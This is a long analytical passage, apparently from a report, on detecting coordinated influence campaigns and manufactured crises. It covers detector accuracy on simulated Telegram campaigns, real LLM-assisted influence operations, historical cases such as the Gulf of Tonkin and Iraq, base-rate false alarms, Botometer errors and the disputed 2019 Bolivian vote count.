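| Detector looks for | AUC when the campaign had that pattern | AUC when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared links | 1.00 | 0.48–0.51 |
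| Simultaneous posting | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar words | 1.00 (copied text) | 0.63–0.98 (reworded text) |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 (four campaign posts a day) | 0.87–0.94 (one a day) |

The first three detectors worked only on the pattern they were built for. An AUC of 0.36 means ordinary channels usually looked more suspicious than the campaign, probably because ordinary channels sometimes copy one another. Comparing words still worked fairly well on most reworded campaigns, but much less well on a campaign of only five channels.

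### Loud and quiet campaigns

The last detector, semantic similarity, uses a program that turns each post into a list of numbers. Posts with similar meanings get similar lists, even if one is in English and the other in Russian. For each pair of channels, the detector measures the strength of their tie by counting matching posts and dividing by √(n₁n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the channels' post counts. With 50 matches, two news channels with 1,000 posts each have a tie of 0.05, while two campaign channels with 200 posts each have a tie of 0.25. Without this correction, large channels covering the same events ranked above the campaign.

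Semantic similarity had an AUC of 1.00 for all 18 versions with four campaign posts a day, including those in two languages and those that ran during the war. If an analyst had checked as many top-ranked channels as the campaign had members, at least 87% of those channels would have belonged to the campaign. A group that keeps repeating one idea stands out however it phrases the idea, so the prediction that varied wording defeats detectors is too broad.

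Quiet campaigns were much harder to find. Each channel made one campaign post a day instead of four, which cut the campaign's share of its output from 29% to 9%. The two quiet versions also made vaguer claims, with no distinctive names to match. The AUC was 0.94 when the channels paraphrased the claim and 0.87 for the persona campaign, but few campaign channels ranked in the top ten. The paraphrase campaign had only one there on average, and the persona campaign had only about one in total across the three repetitions.

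An AUC of 0.87 means that a typical campaign channel ranks above 87% of ordinary channels. With 195 ordinary channels, about 25 still rank above it, so ordinary channels could fill the top ten.

The researchers tested quiet campaigns only in the calm fortnight. A wartime test would probably have been harder, because many channels discuss the same events at once, but the study doesn't show how much harder.

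### Who gets flagged by mistake

When set to catch 80% of the channels in the quiet persona campaign, the semantic detector also flagged 16.6% of ordinary channels. At the same catch rate, it flagged no more than 0.3% of ordinary channels for campaigns with four posts a day.

The detector wrongly flagged 30% of the channels that the researchers classed as alternative geopolitics, 29% of those that collect open-source intelligence and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones and no Israeli ones. Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute this to channels that relay the same news agencies or echo one another, which makes their output look coordinated.

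Different detectors can harm different groups. In the wartime test, the detector that compared words flagged five of the eight Israeli channels in the data (62.5%) and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. Percentages for such small groups are rough.

Errors that fall unevenly across groups can shift measured support by changing each group's share of the comments, which is called a composition effect. Suppose two political camps post equal numbers of genuine comments on surveillance, with 80% support in one and 20% in the other, so total support is 50%. If the company mistakenly deletes 30% of the first camp's comments and 2% of the second's, measured support falls to 45%.

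### Detectors inside a simulated platform

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated version of the platform, in which a language model wrote the posts for 100 of the channels. For each channel, the model received eight real posts as examples of style and posted at roughly the channel's usual rate. Its news came from the real messages of 20 state-affiliated channels, and its instructions did not mention a war.

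The simulated channels followed events fairly well. Their daily number of posts about the conflict correlated at 0.86 with the real number, compared with 0.64 for a statistical model that simply posted more when official channels did. But on the first day of the war, the simulated channels' posts about the conflict rose only 2.2-fold, while the real channels' posts rose 10.6-fold.

When the researchers added campaigns to this platform, every detector failed. The semantic detector's AUC fell to about 0.6, even on the kind of paraphrased campaign it had detected perfectly in the real data. To catch 80% of the campaign's channels, it also had to flag 62 to 72 of the 120 ordinary channels.

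The main reason was that all the simulated channels looked coordinated even without a campaign, because one model had written everything in reaction to the same news. Without one, a typical simulated channel had a semantic coordination score of 6.1, about 40 times the 0.14 of a typical real channel.

The campaign channels also published about 45 cover posts a day here instead of ten, which reduced the campaign's share of their output to about 8%. The share was similar in the quiet campaigns, at 9%, and the detector still had an AUC of at least 0.87 on them in the real data. Dilution therefore probably explains only part of the failure.

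This result is a problem for the proposal to test detectors on simulated platforms, because a detector could fail there and still work in reality. It may also mean that campaigns will become harder to find if more real people use language models to write their posts, which could make ordinary discussion more uniform.

When the researchers let the simulation's ordinary channels read the campaign's posts, between 10 and 15 of them also adopted its claims and restated them in their own words. None did when the researchers kept the posts out of their feeds.

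In each run with a paraphrased campaign, the semantic detector wrongly flagged 11 of the 15 persuaded channels (73%), compared with about 54% of all ordinary channels. Persuasion seems to have raised the risk of being wrongly flagged, though that risk was already high. Deleting persuaded sources from a real count of opinion would remove people who now hold the view, however they came to it.

*TeleTwin* tests particular tactics under controlled conditions and doesn't estimate how many real campaigns escape detection. Its campaigns were synthetic, used channels with only two weeks of history, and didn't adapt to the detectors. Real operators might combine tactics or use older accounts, which could make them harder to find. They might also make careless mistakes, absent from the synthetic campaigns, that could make them easier to find.

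### Groups too small to find

Quiet groups are also hard to find for mathematical reasons. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) calculate a p-value for each pair of accounts that act on the same items, such as posts or links. The p-value is the chance that two independent accounts would act so close together in time. The researchers convert it to the score −ln p − 1, which averages zero for independent pairs.

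Suppose k of n accounts are coordinating, and the pairs among them have an average score of μ. For a small group, no test is reliable if μ is below roughly

√(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1))

The fast tests they study need a μ of about √n / (k − 1). The table applies both formulas to a population of 10,000 accounts. Brackets show the p-value at which a pair would get each score.

| Coordinated accounts | No reliable test below | Fast tests work above |
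|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.24 (p = 0.11) | 11.1 (p = 0.000006) |
| 100 | 0.31 (p = 0.27) | 1.01 (p = 0.13) |

A fast test can detect a group of ten accounts only if they act almost identically, but it can detect a group of 100 from much weaker similarities. An operator who makes each account quieter and adds accounts to compensate therefore loses part of the benefit of being quiet. Antonakaki and Ioannidis didn't test this trade-off, since both of their quiet campaigns had ten channels.

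Combining signals from several kinds of behaviour also helps. In theory, four independent and equally strong signals halve the thresholds. The gain was smaller in the 26 labelled real operations that Iannucci and colleagues examined, because accounts in the same operation often behaved differently.

These real operations also show that a dense cluster does not prove a campaign. With one definition of chance, the theory classed ten combinations of operation and behaviour as undetectable. In all ten, a statistical test found unusually strong structure in the data, but the accounts the method picked out matched the operation no better than a random selection would.

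How coincidental timing is defined matters most in a crisis. When the researchers treated close timing as suspicious whenever the overall period of activity didn't explain it, detection looked easy in 84% of cases. When they also allowed for many people reacting to the same popular item, the figure fell to 36%. Part of the drop came from having too few ordinary accounts for comparison, but an analyst working just after an attack would have to make a similar allowance.

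The crudest definitions of chance still recovered the labelled accounts best, which suggests that these operations made little effort to blend in. Iannucci and colleagues suspect that platforms had mostly caught the operations that were easy to catch. If so, detectors that do well on known campaigns may do worse on those the platforms missed.

### Detection of real campaigns

Investigators have found real campaigns that used language models. DFRLab's *Digital occupation* (2025), a joint report with the company OpenMinds, identified 3,634 automated accounts that posted pro-Russian comments in Telegram channels for people in occupied parts of Ukraine. The investigators searched 2.9 million comments from 110 channels for accounts that posted unusually often or repeated the same comments. Odd profiles, such as a woman's photograph with a man's name, were another clue.

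The operators appear to have used language models to reword comments, but only about a third of the 316,000 comments were unique. Some of the rewording went wrong and produced nonsense or even anti-Russian messages. Posting times did not help detect the campaign because they closely resembled those of real users.

This campaign was loud, with accounts posting an average of 84 comments a day in these channels. Those that posted less tended to survive longer on Telegram. DFRLab's success therefore fits the results for loud campaigns in *TeleTwin* but is little evidence about quiet ones. DFRLab had no independent list of the operation's accounts, so it couldn't measure how many of them it missed or how many real people it flagged.

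Companies that provide language models can see who asks for the text. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a user who generated batches of short comments, which accounts on X and Telegram then posted as if from different parts of the world. An analyst on either platform would see only the separate accounts, not the one user who generated their comments.

In October 2026 OpenAI exposed an Iranian operation that had placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that one of these journalists claimed to be American, but Instagram's data placed his account in Iran. The earliest article dated from July 2025, more than a year before OpenAI exposed the operation.

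OpenAI exposed a Russian operation at the same time. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, it ran a research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The staff wrote their own reports, so a search for machine-written text would have missed most of the reports. The operators gave themselves away partly by using ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors, according to an outside expert quoted in KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

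A provider can see only what people do with its own models, and it chooses which cases to publish. OpenAI didn't disclose how many accounts were involved. These cases show that investigators can catch campaigns using evidence of their origin, but not how many they miss.

### What longer histories might add

Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest that account history, changes in network position and the direction of influence could help separate a campaign from the channels it has persuaded. For example, a channel that regularly makes claims before others repeat them is more likely to be a source than a follower. The campaign channels in their study were too new to test this.

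A longer record would also reduce accidental matches, because a channel with one campaign post a day produces 14 in two weeks but 365 in a year. Real channels that relay the same agencies would still resemble each other, however long the record. It is more useful to compare those channels with their own past, because a channel that has always echoed its neighbours is less suspicious than one that suddenly starts to.

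An account's history can reveal crude changes of identity. One account in the Telegram network had a woman's name in December 2024 and a man's by May 2025, under the same username. The method of Ariyarathne and colleagues, which compares how accounts change over time, also did well on past influence campaigns. Swarms that keep consistent identities and memories might avoid such mistakes, but they would still need time to build a convincing past.

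A one-off poll or public consultation has no such history, so its organiser would have to rely mainly on evidence of where each submission came from.

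## Can a manufactured crisis be told from a real one?

Checking where each submission came from won't expose a false crisis if real people wrote them all. They might be responding to a staged attack, a ship's crew misreading its instruments, or a threat that officials exaggerated, and they would react as sincerely as they would to a real crisis. The tests described so far examine only that reaction, so telling the two apart also requires evidence about the event itself.

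### Why the usual tests pass

Suppose someone staged the attack in the surveillance example and the public doesn't know. Support rises from 40% to 58%, and the company runs all its checks.

If a staged attack led 1,000 real people to change their stated preferences, the usual checks could miss the manipulation. An identity check would confirm that they are separate people. A coordination detector would find many of them using the same phrases within the same hour, but an analyst who allows for breaking news would excuse this whether or not the attack was staged. Their answers would shift suddenly, as they would after any outside shock. A panel would confirm that individuals changed their answers, and they may keep the new ones for as long as they believe the attack was genuine. A waiting period helps only if the truth comes out before it ends.

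More data of the same kind would not solve the problem. By the rules of probability, a poll changes the odds that a crisis is real as follows:

odds after the poll = odds before the poll × P(answers | real) / P(answers | staged)

The two probabilities are the chances of getting these answers if the event was real and if it was staged. If respondents know the event only through reports, and the reports would be the same in both cases, the two probabilities are equal. The fraction is then 1, and the poll doesn't change the odds, however many people answer it. The fraction can differ from 1 only if some respondents know something that isn't in the reports, perhaps because they were at the scene. Even then, the company would learn more by interviewing them as witnesses than by asking for their views on surveillance.

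### The Gulf of Tonkin, 1964

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the USS Maddox, an American destroyer in the Gulf of Tonkin. That attack is beyond doubt, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008). Two days later, the Navy reported a second attack, this time on two destroyers. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam on 5 August, and on 7 August Congress passed a resolution that let him use force in the region.

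The evidence is now strong that the second attack never happened. Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), reviewed the intercepted messages in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*. He found that North Vietnam's navy had spent the night salvaging two boats damaged on 2 August. He also found that the NSA's summary reports had left out nearly 90% of the relevant intercepts, and that the government's main proof of an attack was a translation that combined two unrelated messages.

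The Gulf of Tonkin crisis is better described as misreported than staged. In Hanyok's account, analysts made mistakes and then passed on only the material that supported the Navy's claim. He did not find a plot to invent evidence. In a reply, NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), the agency's director of policy found the case against a second attack convincing. But he also set out to refute some of Hanyok's other statements, as Hanyok explains in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006).

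Captain John Herrick, the commander at the scene, radioed within hours of the reported attack that he was unsure about many aspects of it. By the time Johnson signed the resolution on 10 August, several senior officials, and probably Johnson himself, had concluded that the attack had likely not occurred, according to the Miller Center's *The Tonkin Gulf Resolution*. In 1968 the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, was still telling senators that the intercepts were "unimpeachable". The NSA released its documents only in 2005 and 2006.

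The Vietnam War Commemoration's *Tonkin Gulf Resolution* cites a survey taken after 4 August in which 85% approved of how Johnson had handled the incidents and 3% disapproved. The historian Chris Oppe told The World (2017) that Johnson's approval rose "30 percent overnight", but a figure quoted in an interview is weaker evidence than the poll itself.

The false report explains only part of this support, because people were also reacting to the real attack of 2 August and to Johnson's response. About six weeks later, in a nearly identical episode, Johnson was more sceptical and did not retaliate. This suggests that the doubtful August report became a national crisis partly because he treated it as one.

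A baseline is also hard to establish, because pollsters could not have asked about Johnson's handling of the incidents before they happened, and few Americans had firm views on Vietnam. *Vietnam and the 1964 Election* (Lerner, 1995) cites a May 1964 Gallup poll in which 63% of respondents were paying no attention to events there.

Support for Johnson's Vietnam policies eventually fell by 19 points between March 1966 and March 1967. Lerner treats this as the usual end of a rally in a long war. An analyst with only the poll figures would probably have agreed, and would have had no reason to ask whether the second Gulf of Tonkin attack had happened.

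### Testimony about Kuwait, 1990

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. That October, a 15-year-old girl introduced only as Nayirah told a group of US congressmen that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators in a Kuwaiti hospital and leave them to die. Congress authorised war in January 1991. A year later, the American public learned that Nayirah was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador in Washington, and that a public relations firm working for a group funded largely by Kuwait's government had helped arrange her testimony. Human rights investigators found no reliable evidence for the incubator deaths.

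The testimony probably made some people angrier, but its effect on support for the war is hard to isolate. The invasion was real, Iraqi forces had committed other abuses, and American troops were already in Saudi Arabia when she spoke. Polls taken before and after her testimony would also have reflected whatever else happened in those weeks.

### Weapons in Iraq, 2002–2003

Before the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, George W. Bush's administration argued that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and was helping al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks of September 2001. Inspectors never found the weapons stockpiles that officials had described. People still dispute whether the officials deceived the public or were mistaken.

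Kull, Ramsay and Lewis (2003) traced public opinion through this period in *Misperceptions, the Media, and the Iraq War*. In a poll on 4–5 March, 36% agreed that the United States needed to act at once, while 59% wanted to wait for United Nations approval. After the war began, between 69% and 74% said that using force was the right decision. The questions differed, so the gap between the results is only a rough measure of the change in opinion.

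Much of that wartime majority was predictable. Between December and February, Kull and colleagues had asked people to imagine that Bush invaded without UN approval. Between 33% and 43% said they would agree with him, and another 25–27% would not agree but would support him anyway. A new claim about weapons is not needed to explain why those people backed the president when the war came.

Kull and colleagues used polls from June to September 2003 to study three false beliefs: that US forces had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, that they had found clear evidence that Iraq was working closely with al-Qaeda, and that most people in the world favoured the war. They asked 1,362 people about all three.

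| False beliefs held | Share of respondents | Thought going to war was the best thing to do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 23% |
| One | 32% | 53% |
| Two | 20% | 78% |
| All three | 8% | 86% |

Overall support in this table works out at about 49%. If the false beliefs explained the whole pattern, support without them would have been 23%, so they would account for about 26 points. That estimate is probably far too high, because Bush's voters were more likely to hold the false beliefs and also had other reasons to support his war. On average, 45% of people who planned to vote for Bush held each false belief, compared with 17% of those who planned to vote Democratic. After adjusting for voting intention, news source and several other factors, Kull and colleagues still found that the odds of supporting the war were 4.3 times higher among people with at least one false belief, though they didn't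 regard this as proof that the beliefs caused the support.

Timing is another difficulty. Nobody could believe that US forces had found weapons in Iraq until those forces were there, so this belief can't have produced the support that existed before the invasion. Kull and colleagues think many people accepted such claims because the claims eased their doubts about a war already under way, which would mean their support for the war came before the false belief.

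The comparison may also miss the belief that mattered most. In August 2002, 55% of Americans thought Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and another 39% thought it was trying to develop them. Because 94% believed Iraq either had these weapons or was seeking them, that belief could hardly distinguish the war's supporters from its opponents. It would therefore look unimportant in a correlation, even though the administration might not have been able to win support for the war without it.

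The false beliefs clustered by news source. Among people who relied mainly on Fox News, 80% held at least one, compared with 23% of those who relied on public broadcasters, though the second group was small. A coordination detector might have flagged these audiences, even though they were real people who had watched the same coverage.

### Correct the belief and ask again

These cases suggest a narrower test than asking people whether they endorse a change on reflection. The company would identify the factual belief behind the new preference and have an independent party check whether it is true. If it is false, the company would correct it and ask the original question again.

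Something similar happened by accident in 2003. The share of Americans who believed that US forces had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq fell from 34% in May to 23% in late June, then to 15% after the head of the search, David Kay, issued an interim report. Between May and November, the share who thought the war was the right decision fell from 68% to 57%. But the occupation was also going badly, so some people may have turned against the war for that reason instead.

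The company can avoid this confusion by correcting a random half of its panel before asking the question again. Suppose officials' claim that the bombers were planning a second attack turns out to be false. The company tells 500 panellists this before asking about surveillance again, and tells the other 500 afterwards. Support is 51% in the first group and 58% in the second. Both groups have lived through the same weeks, so other news can't easily explain the gap. The standard error of the difference is about 3.1 points, so a 7-point gap is probably not due to chance.

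Random correction also avoids relying on people to know their own reasons, which Wu's participants often didn't. But the company should correct all the important false claims together. In the Iraq polls, people with two false beliefs supported the war nearly as often as people with three. If that pattern reflects cause and effect, correcting one of the three beliefs would barely reduce support, and an analyst who tested them one at a time might wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

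Verifying the facts of a crisis is the hardest part. In 1964, officials who relied on the NSA's summaries were checking the Navy's claim against material the NSA had selected to support it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 1964 Gulf of Tonkin Resolution* points out that Congress did not investigate the facts before it voted. A company that runs an AI assistant would have even less access to secret intelligence, and it might have to judge a crisis decades before the evidence became public.

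The company could still ask people, "Would you support this if there had been no plan for a second attack?" Answers to hypothetical questions are not always reliable, but the winter polls on Iraq came fairly close to what happened in the spring. If support depended heavily on a claim that nobody outside the government could check, the company would have a good reason to delay any change it couldn't reverse.

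### What survives a correction

A false claim may continue to affect people's attitudes even after they accept a correction. Thorson (2016), in *Belief Echoes*, found this in three experiments on negative political information, even when the correction came immediately and effectively discredited the claim. Thorson calls the remaining influence a belief echo, and her results suggest that it can arise automatically or through deliberate reasoning. In the deliberate case, someone might accept that a politician didn't take a particular bribe but reason that an honest politician would never have attracted the accusation.

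Researchers have offered several explanations for this continued influence effect. In *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) propose that people draw broader conclusions from a false claim, such as what kind of person its subject is. A correction of the original claim may leave those conclusions in place. In the surveillance example, someone could learn that there was no second plan and still think the country is full of hidden bombers.

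The echo can change the company's decision. Suppose 46% of people would favour surveillance if nobody had heard the false report. The report adds 12 points, and the correction removes only seven. The company sees 51% and concludes that a majority still favours surveillance after the correction, although there would have been no majority without the report. It can't measure the remaining five points directly, because it would need a comparable group that had never heard the report, and after a national crisis there may not be one.

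The seven-point fall could also overstate the false report's effect. People who learn that officials misled them may oppose surveillance out of anger, so the fall may include a reaction to the deceit as well as the loss of the false belief. The company therefore shouldn't treat the fall as a minimum estimate of the report's effect.

Corrections can also wear off. Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, report that people update their beliefs very well at first but rarely sustain the change. If support returned to 58% two months later, the company might think people had reconsidered, when many had forgotten the correction. It should therefore repeat the factual question alongside the surveillance question. The company has less reason to fear that correcting a claim will strengthen belief in it, since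 recent experiments have mostly not found this effect, and unreliable measurement may explain many of the apparent cases.

### Real events and convenient remedies

The correction test works only if the public holds a false belief, and it may not hold one when officials exploit a real crisis. The event happened, the public knows the facts, and only the officials' framing or proposed response is opportunistic.

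Manufacture and exploitation can also occur in the same crisis. This one included a reported attack that didn't happen and a real attack on the Maddox on 2 August, which officials misleadingly described as unprovoked. South Vietnamese commandos had been raiding islands and coastal sites in North Vietnam under a programme that the United States helped to plan and supply, and Hanyok thinks the raids and the Maddox's presence nearby together set off the confrontation. The programme's plans, drawn up before August, had a bombing campaign against North Vietnam as their final step. By early that autumn, according to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 2b*, from the Defense Department's secret history of the war, officials had agreed to begin strikes at some future date and increase them gradually.

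Preference statistics can't distinguish a manufactured crisis from a real one. If officials propose bulk surveillance after a real attack, the public hears the same speech whether the officials sincerely believe the programme will prevent another attack or have wanted it for years, so the poll will look the same in both cases. The cases differ in the officials' motives, and the respondents know no more about those than the company does.

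Even if the officials are sincere, the company can at least test whether support depends on how they framed the choice. It could ask half the panel about bulk surveillance alone and offer the other half an alternative, such as court-approved surveillance of named suspects. If most supporters preferred the alternative, the 58% would be weak evidence that people wanted bulk surveillance specifically.

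Evidence of motive has to come from elsewhere, such as documents that show when officials first proposed the programme and what they expected from it. Even a draft written before the attack is ambiguous, because its writers may have been waiting for an excuse or may have foreseen a real danger and prepared for it.

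## How many alarms are false, and what they cost

A company often has to make a decision long before evidence about motives appears, so it may have little to rely on except a detector's alarm, which may well be false if manipulation is rare.

### Rare campaigns

On Telegram, Antonakaki and Ioannidis's semantic detector had a false positive rate of at most 0.3% for loud campaigns and 16.6% for a quiet one. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 channels belong to campaigns, and a detector finds 80 of them. It would also wrongly flag at most about 30 of the other 9,900 channels at the lower rate, and about 1,640 at the higher one.

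| | Loud campaigns (0.3%) | Quiet campaign (16.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign channels flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Ordinary channels flagged | About 30 | About 1,640 |
| Precision | 73% | Under 5% |

The general formula is

precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

where b is the base rate, d is the share of campaign channels that the detector finds, and f is the false positive rate. Here b is only 1%, so ordinary channels outnumber campaign channels by 99 to 1, and f has far more influence than d. Finding all 100 campaign channels in the quiet case would raise precision only to about 6%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to about 9%.

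*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer networks. Its example is a small network that produces 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If the software catches both and raises a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless events, about two-thirds of its alarms are correct. If the false alarm rate is one in 1,000, which still sounds low, there are about 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of all alarms are correct.

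Axelsson expected the person on duty to start ignoring the alarms long before that point. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators stop trusting a device when half its alarms are false.

A detector with low precision can still help an investigator decide where to look first. In the quiet case, a flagged channel has nearly a 5% chance of belonging to the campaign, compared with about 0.2% for an unflagged one. But if the company deleted every flagged channel, it would silence about 20 ordinary channels for each campaign channel it removed.

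### Watching many signals

Repeated testing also produces false alarms. The standard test for rises and falls in a weekly poll raises a false one about every 465 weeks if nothing has changed. A company that tracks 200 questions this way should expect 200 × 52 / 465, or about 22 false alarms a year. If two real manipulations also occur that year and the test catches both, only about 8% of the alarms are correct.

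To limit false alarms to one a year across all 200 questions, the company would have to raise the threshold until each question produced one every 200 years. On the SAS figures, the test would then take nearly 17 weeks to detect a rise of one standard error, about six weeks longer than with the lower threshold.

These 22 alarms come from sampling noise alone. A crisis such as an attack might also shift the answers to 50 of the 200 questions at once, and the test would correctly detect those shifts. But if the company treated every alarm as a sign of manipulation, it would have 50 more false alarms in the week when they would do the most harm.

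### When a second test helps

Requiring two tests to agree can remove many false alarms. Suppose a second test has the same error rates as the first in the quiet case, and the two make mistakes independently. Together they flag 64 campaign channels and about 273 ordinary ones, so precision rises from under 5% to 19%, but the company now misses 36 campaign channels instead of 20.

The improvement is much smaller if the tests make mistakes for the same reason. If the second test flags half of the ordinary channels that the first one flagged, about 820 remain and precision is only 7%. This is a realistic concern because Antonakaki and Ioannidis's semantic and word-based detectors both tended to mistakenly flag channels that collect open-source intelligence, which relay the same news agencies. In wartime, the word-based detector flagged 56% of these channels.

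Tests based on different kinds of evidence should share fewer mistakes. A company could combine similarity between posts with records of where the accounts came from, or a program's judgement with people's. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) tested the second combination using data from a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network. The network included 80 bots that had learned by trial and error to spread a message without getting caught. Of the 225 people recruited, 86 took an active part and reported accounts they suspected.

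Combining these reports with the predictions of AI detectors worked better than using either alone. Native English speakers had an F1 score of 0.52, compared with 0.15 for other participants, possibly because they knew more about the American political issues the bots were promoting. Adding more reports from people who all lack the same knowledge would probably not help much, because people also make shared mistakes.

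### People counted as bots

Researchers have already made the base-rate mistake on a large scale. For several years, many studies of Twitter relied on Botometer, a program that scored each account from 0 to 1, with higher scores for those that looked more automated. Researchers typically chose a cut-off and counted every account above it as a bot.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, checked Botometer's scores for 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019. The accounts included openly labelled bots and members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and these bots should have been easy to tell from the politicians. The researchers then reweighted the data to represent a population in which 15% of accounts were bots, a common estimate for Twitter at the time.

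With a cut-off of 0.76, Botometer missed about 80% of the bots, and 41% of the accounts it flagged belonged to humans. When the humans were German politicians, 76% of the flagged accounts were human. These figures imply that Botometer flagged about 2.5% of humans in the full dataset. If only 1% of accounts had been bots, the same error rates would have meant that about 8% of flagged accounts were bots.

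The scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27% of one group of bots scored above the cut-off on some days and below it on others, so a researcher could have got a different answer by running the study a week later.

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, identified a circular argument in studies that used Botometer to measure how common bots were. To minimise mistakes, a classifier should call an account a bot only if

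P(bot) × P(evidence | bot) > P(human) × P(evidence | human)

But P(bot) is the share of accounts that are bots, which these studies were trying to measure. A researcher who expects many bots will choose a low cut-off and so label many accounts as bots.

An earlier study used the 0.76 cut-off and concluded that 9.9% of the followers of German political parties were bots in 2017. Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the exercise in May 2019 and got 51.8%. They closely inspected 109 of the flagged accounts and hundreds more from other studies, and found no social bots, meaning automated accounts that pose as people to manipulate opinion. This shows that many of the supposed bots were ordinary people, though Twitter may still have had bots disguised well enough to pass such an inspection.

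Botometer's performance on familiar accounts could also be misleading. In April 2018 it classified 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots, but in May 2019 it classified only 0.4% as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that its developers had added these politicians to the training data as examples of humans. In May 2019 it still misclassified 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of the staff of a German news agency.

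The developers argued that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 accounts they had counted as errors and found signs of automation in one. A new version of Botometer fixed some of the problems. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* (2022), a study of Twitter during the pandemic, cited laboratory tests in which the new version was nearly perfectly accurate. The study acknowledged that the scores were imprecise but still used a fixed cut-off of 0.5.

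### Fraud tests on vote counts

False alarms can do even more damage in elections. Election forensics is the search for statistical traces of fraud in official results. One well-known method uses Benford's law, which describes the first digits in many datasets whose values span several orders of magnitude. Under this law, the share of numbers that begin with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), or about 30% for 1 and 5% for 9.

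Honest vote counts don't always follow this pattern. Suppose every polling station in a city has between 600 and 800 voters, and a candidate wins 45–60% at each. The candidate's totals then all fall between 270 and 480, so none begins with 1. An analyst who expected Benford's law to hold would report an extreme anomaly in an honest election. Some researchers use the second digit instead, because it depends less on the size of polling stations, but others doubt that this test can distinguish fraud from ordinary voting patterns.

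Other fraud claims rely on the order in which officials count votes. *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?* (Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez, 2022) describes the "early-count mirage", the mistaken belief that an early lead should last in an honest count. After the 2020 US presidential election, a lawsuit claimed that Pennsylvania's late shift towards Joe Biden had a one in a quadrillion chance of happening without fraud. The calculation assumed he would receive as many late-counted votes as early-counted ones, although under 10% of all votes were counted late. Officials had counted postal votes later, and those votes favoured Democrats.

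### Bolivia, 2019

The early-count mirage helped bring down Bolivia's president, Evo Morales. He was running for a fourth term after a court allowed it, although voters had rejected his proposal to abolish term limits in a 2016 referendum. He needed a lead of ten percentage points to avoid a second round.

On the evening of Bolivia's presidential election, 20 October 2019, Evo Morales led by 7.87 points with about 83% of the preliminary count complete. The authorities then published no new results for almost a day. When they resumed, his lead was 10.15 points, and in the final results it was 10.57.

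The Organization of American States (OAS), which was observing the election, expressed "deep concern and surprise" at the change. Its later audit report described "a massive and unexplainable surge in the final 5% of the vote count", without which Morales would have faced a second round.

Idrobo and colleagues found that Morales's share should have risen during an honest count. Bolivia chooses ballot counters at random from the voters registered at each booth, so booths with better-educated voters tend to have better-educated counters, who finish slightly sooner. Better-educated voters were also less likely to support Morales. Nearly all the booths reported within four and a half hours, so at the busiest time a ten-minute delay moved a booth from the 36th to the 46th percentile of the reporting order. The upward trend became much flatter when the researchers adjusted for education, region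 and how rural each area was.

A pause in the count could also produce a sudden jump, because staff picked tally sheets to check at random from those that had already arrived. Suppose 100 sheets arrive one after another, and Morales's share rises by half a point per sheet, from 10% on the first to 59.5% on the last. If staff check the first 50 as they arrive, his share on the 50th is 34.5%. If they then stop overnight while the rest arrive, and check those in random order, his share on them averages about 47%, a jump of nearly 13 points without any fraud.

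The real count jumped after the overnight pause, but the OAS claimed to find a jump slightly earlier, when staff had checked 95% of the sheets. Idrobo and colleagues traced this earlier jump to the OAS's trend line, which averaged nearby results on each side of the 95% mark. Because Morales's share was rising, the average just before the mark relied on earlier, lower results and came out too low, while the average just after it came out too high. When Idrobo and colleagues fitted sloping lines instead, the jump disappeared. Their more formal estimate of the jump was 2.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.4 to 7.3.

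The OAS also reported a late surge in the separate, slower official count. The researcher David Rosnick found that the OAS had sorted the times alphabetically, so that 7:01 p.m. came straight after 7:01 a.m. With the times in the right order, the surge disappeared. Rosnick could find the mistake because the OAS had released its data and code in response to an early draft by Idrobo and colleagues. The OAS stood by its audit, in which the trend was only one of several concerns.

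The economists Diego Escobari and Gary Hoover compared the 2019 count with the 2016 referendum and attributed at least part of Morales's late gains to fraud. Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2024), in *On Unfounded Claims of Electoral Fraud in Bolivia*, replied that Morales's 2019 results had been getting closer to his 2016 results for most of the evening, before publication stopped. They also argued that a wider political divide between town and country could explain why the trends in the two votes differed. Rosnick (2022) argued that Escobari and Hoover's methods detected fraud where none existed. Results from a different statistical model (Mebane 2019) suggested that fraudulent votes had not decided the result, which is compatible with some fraud.

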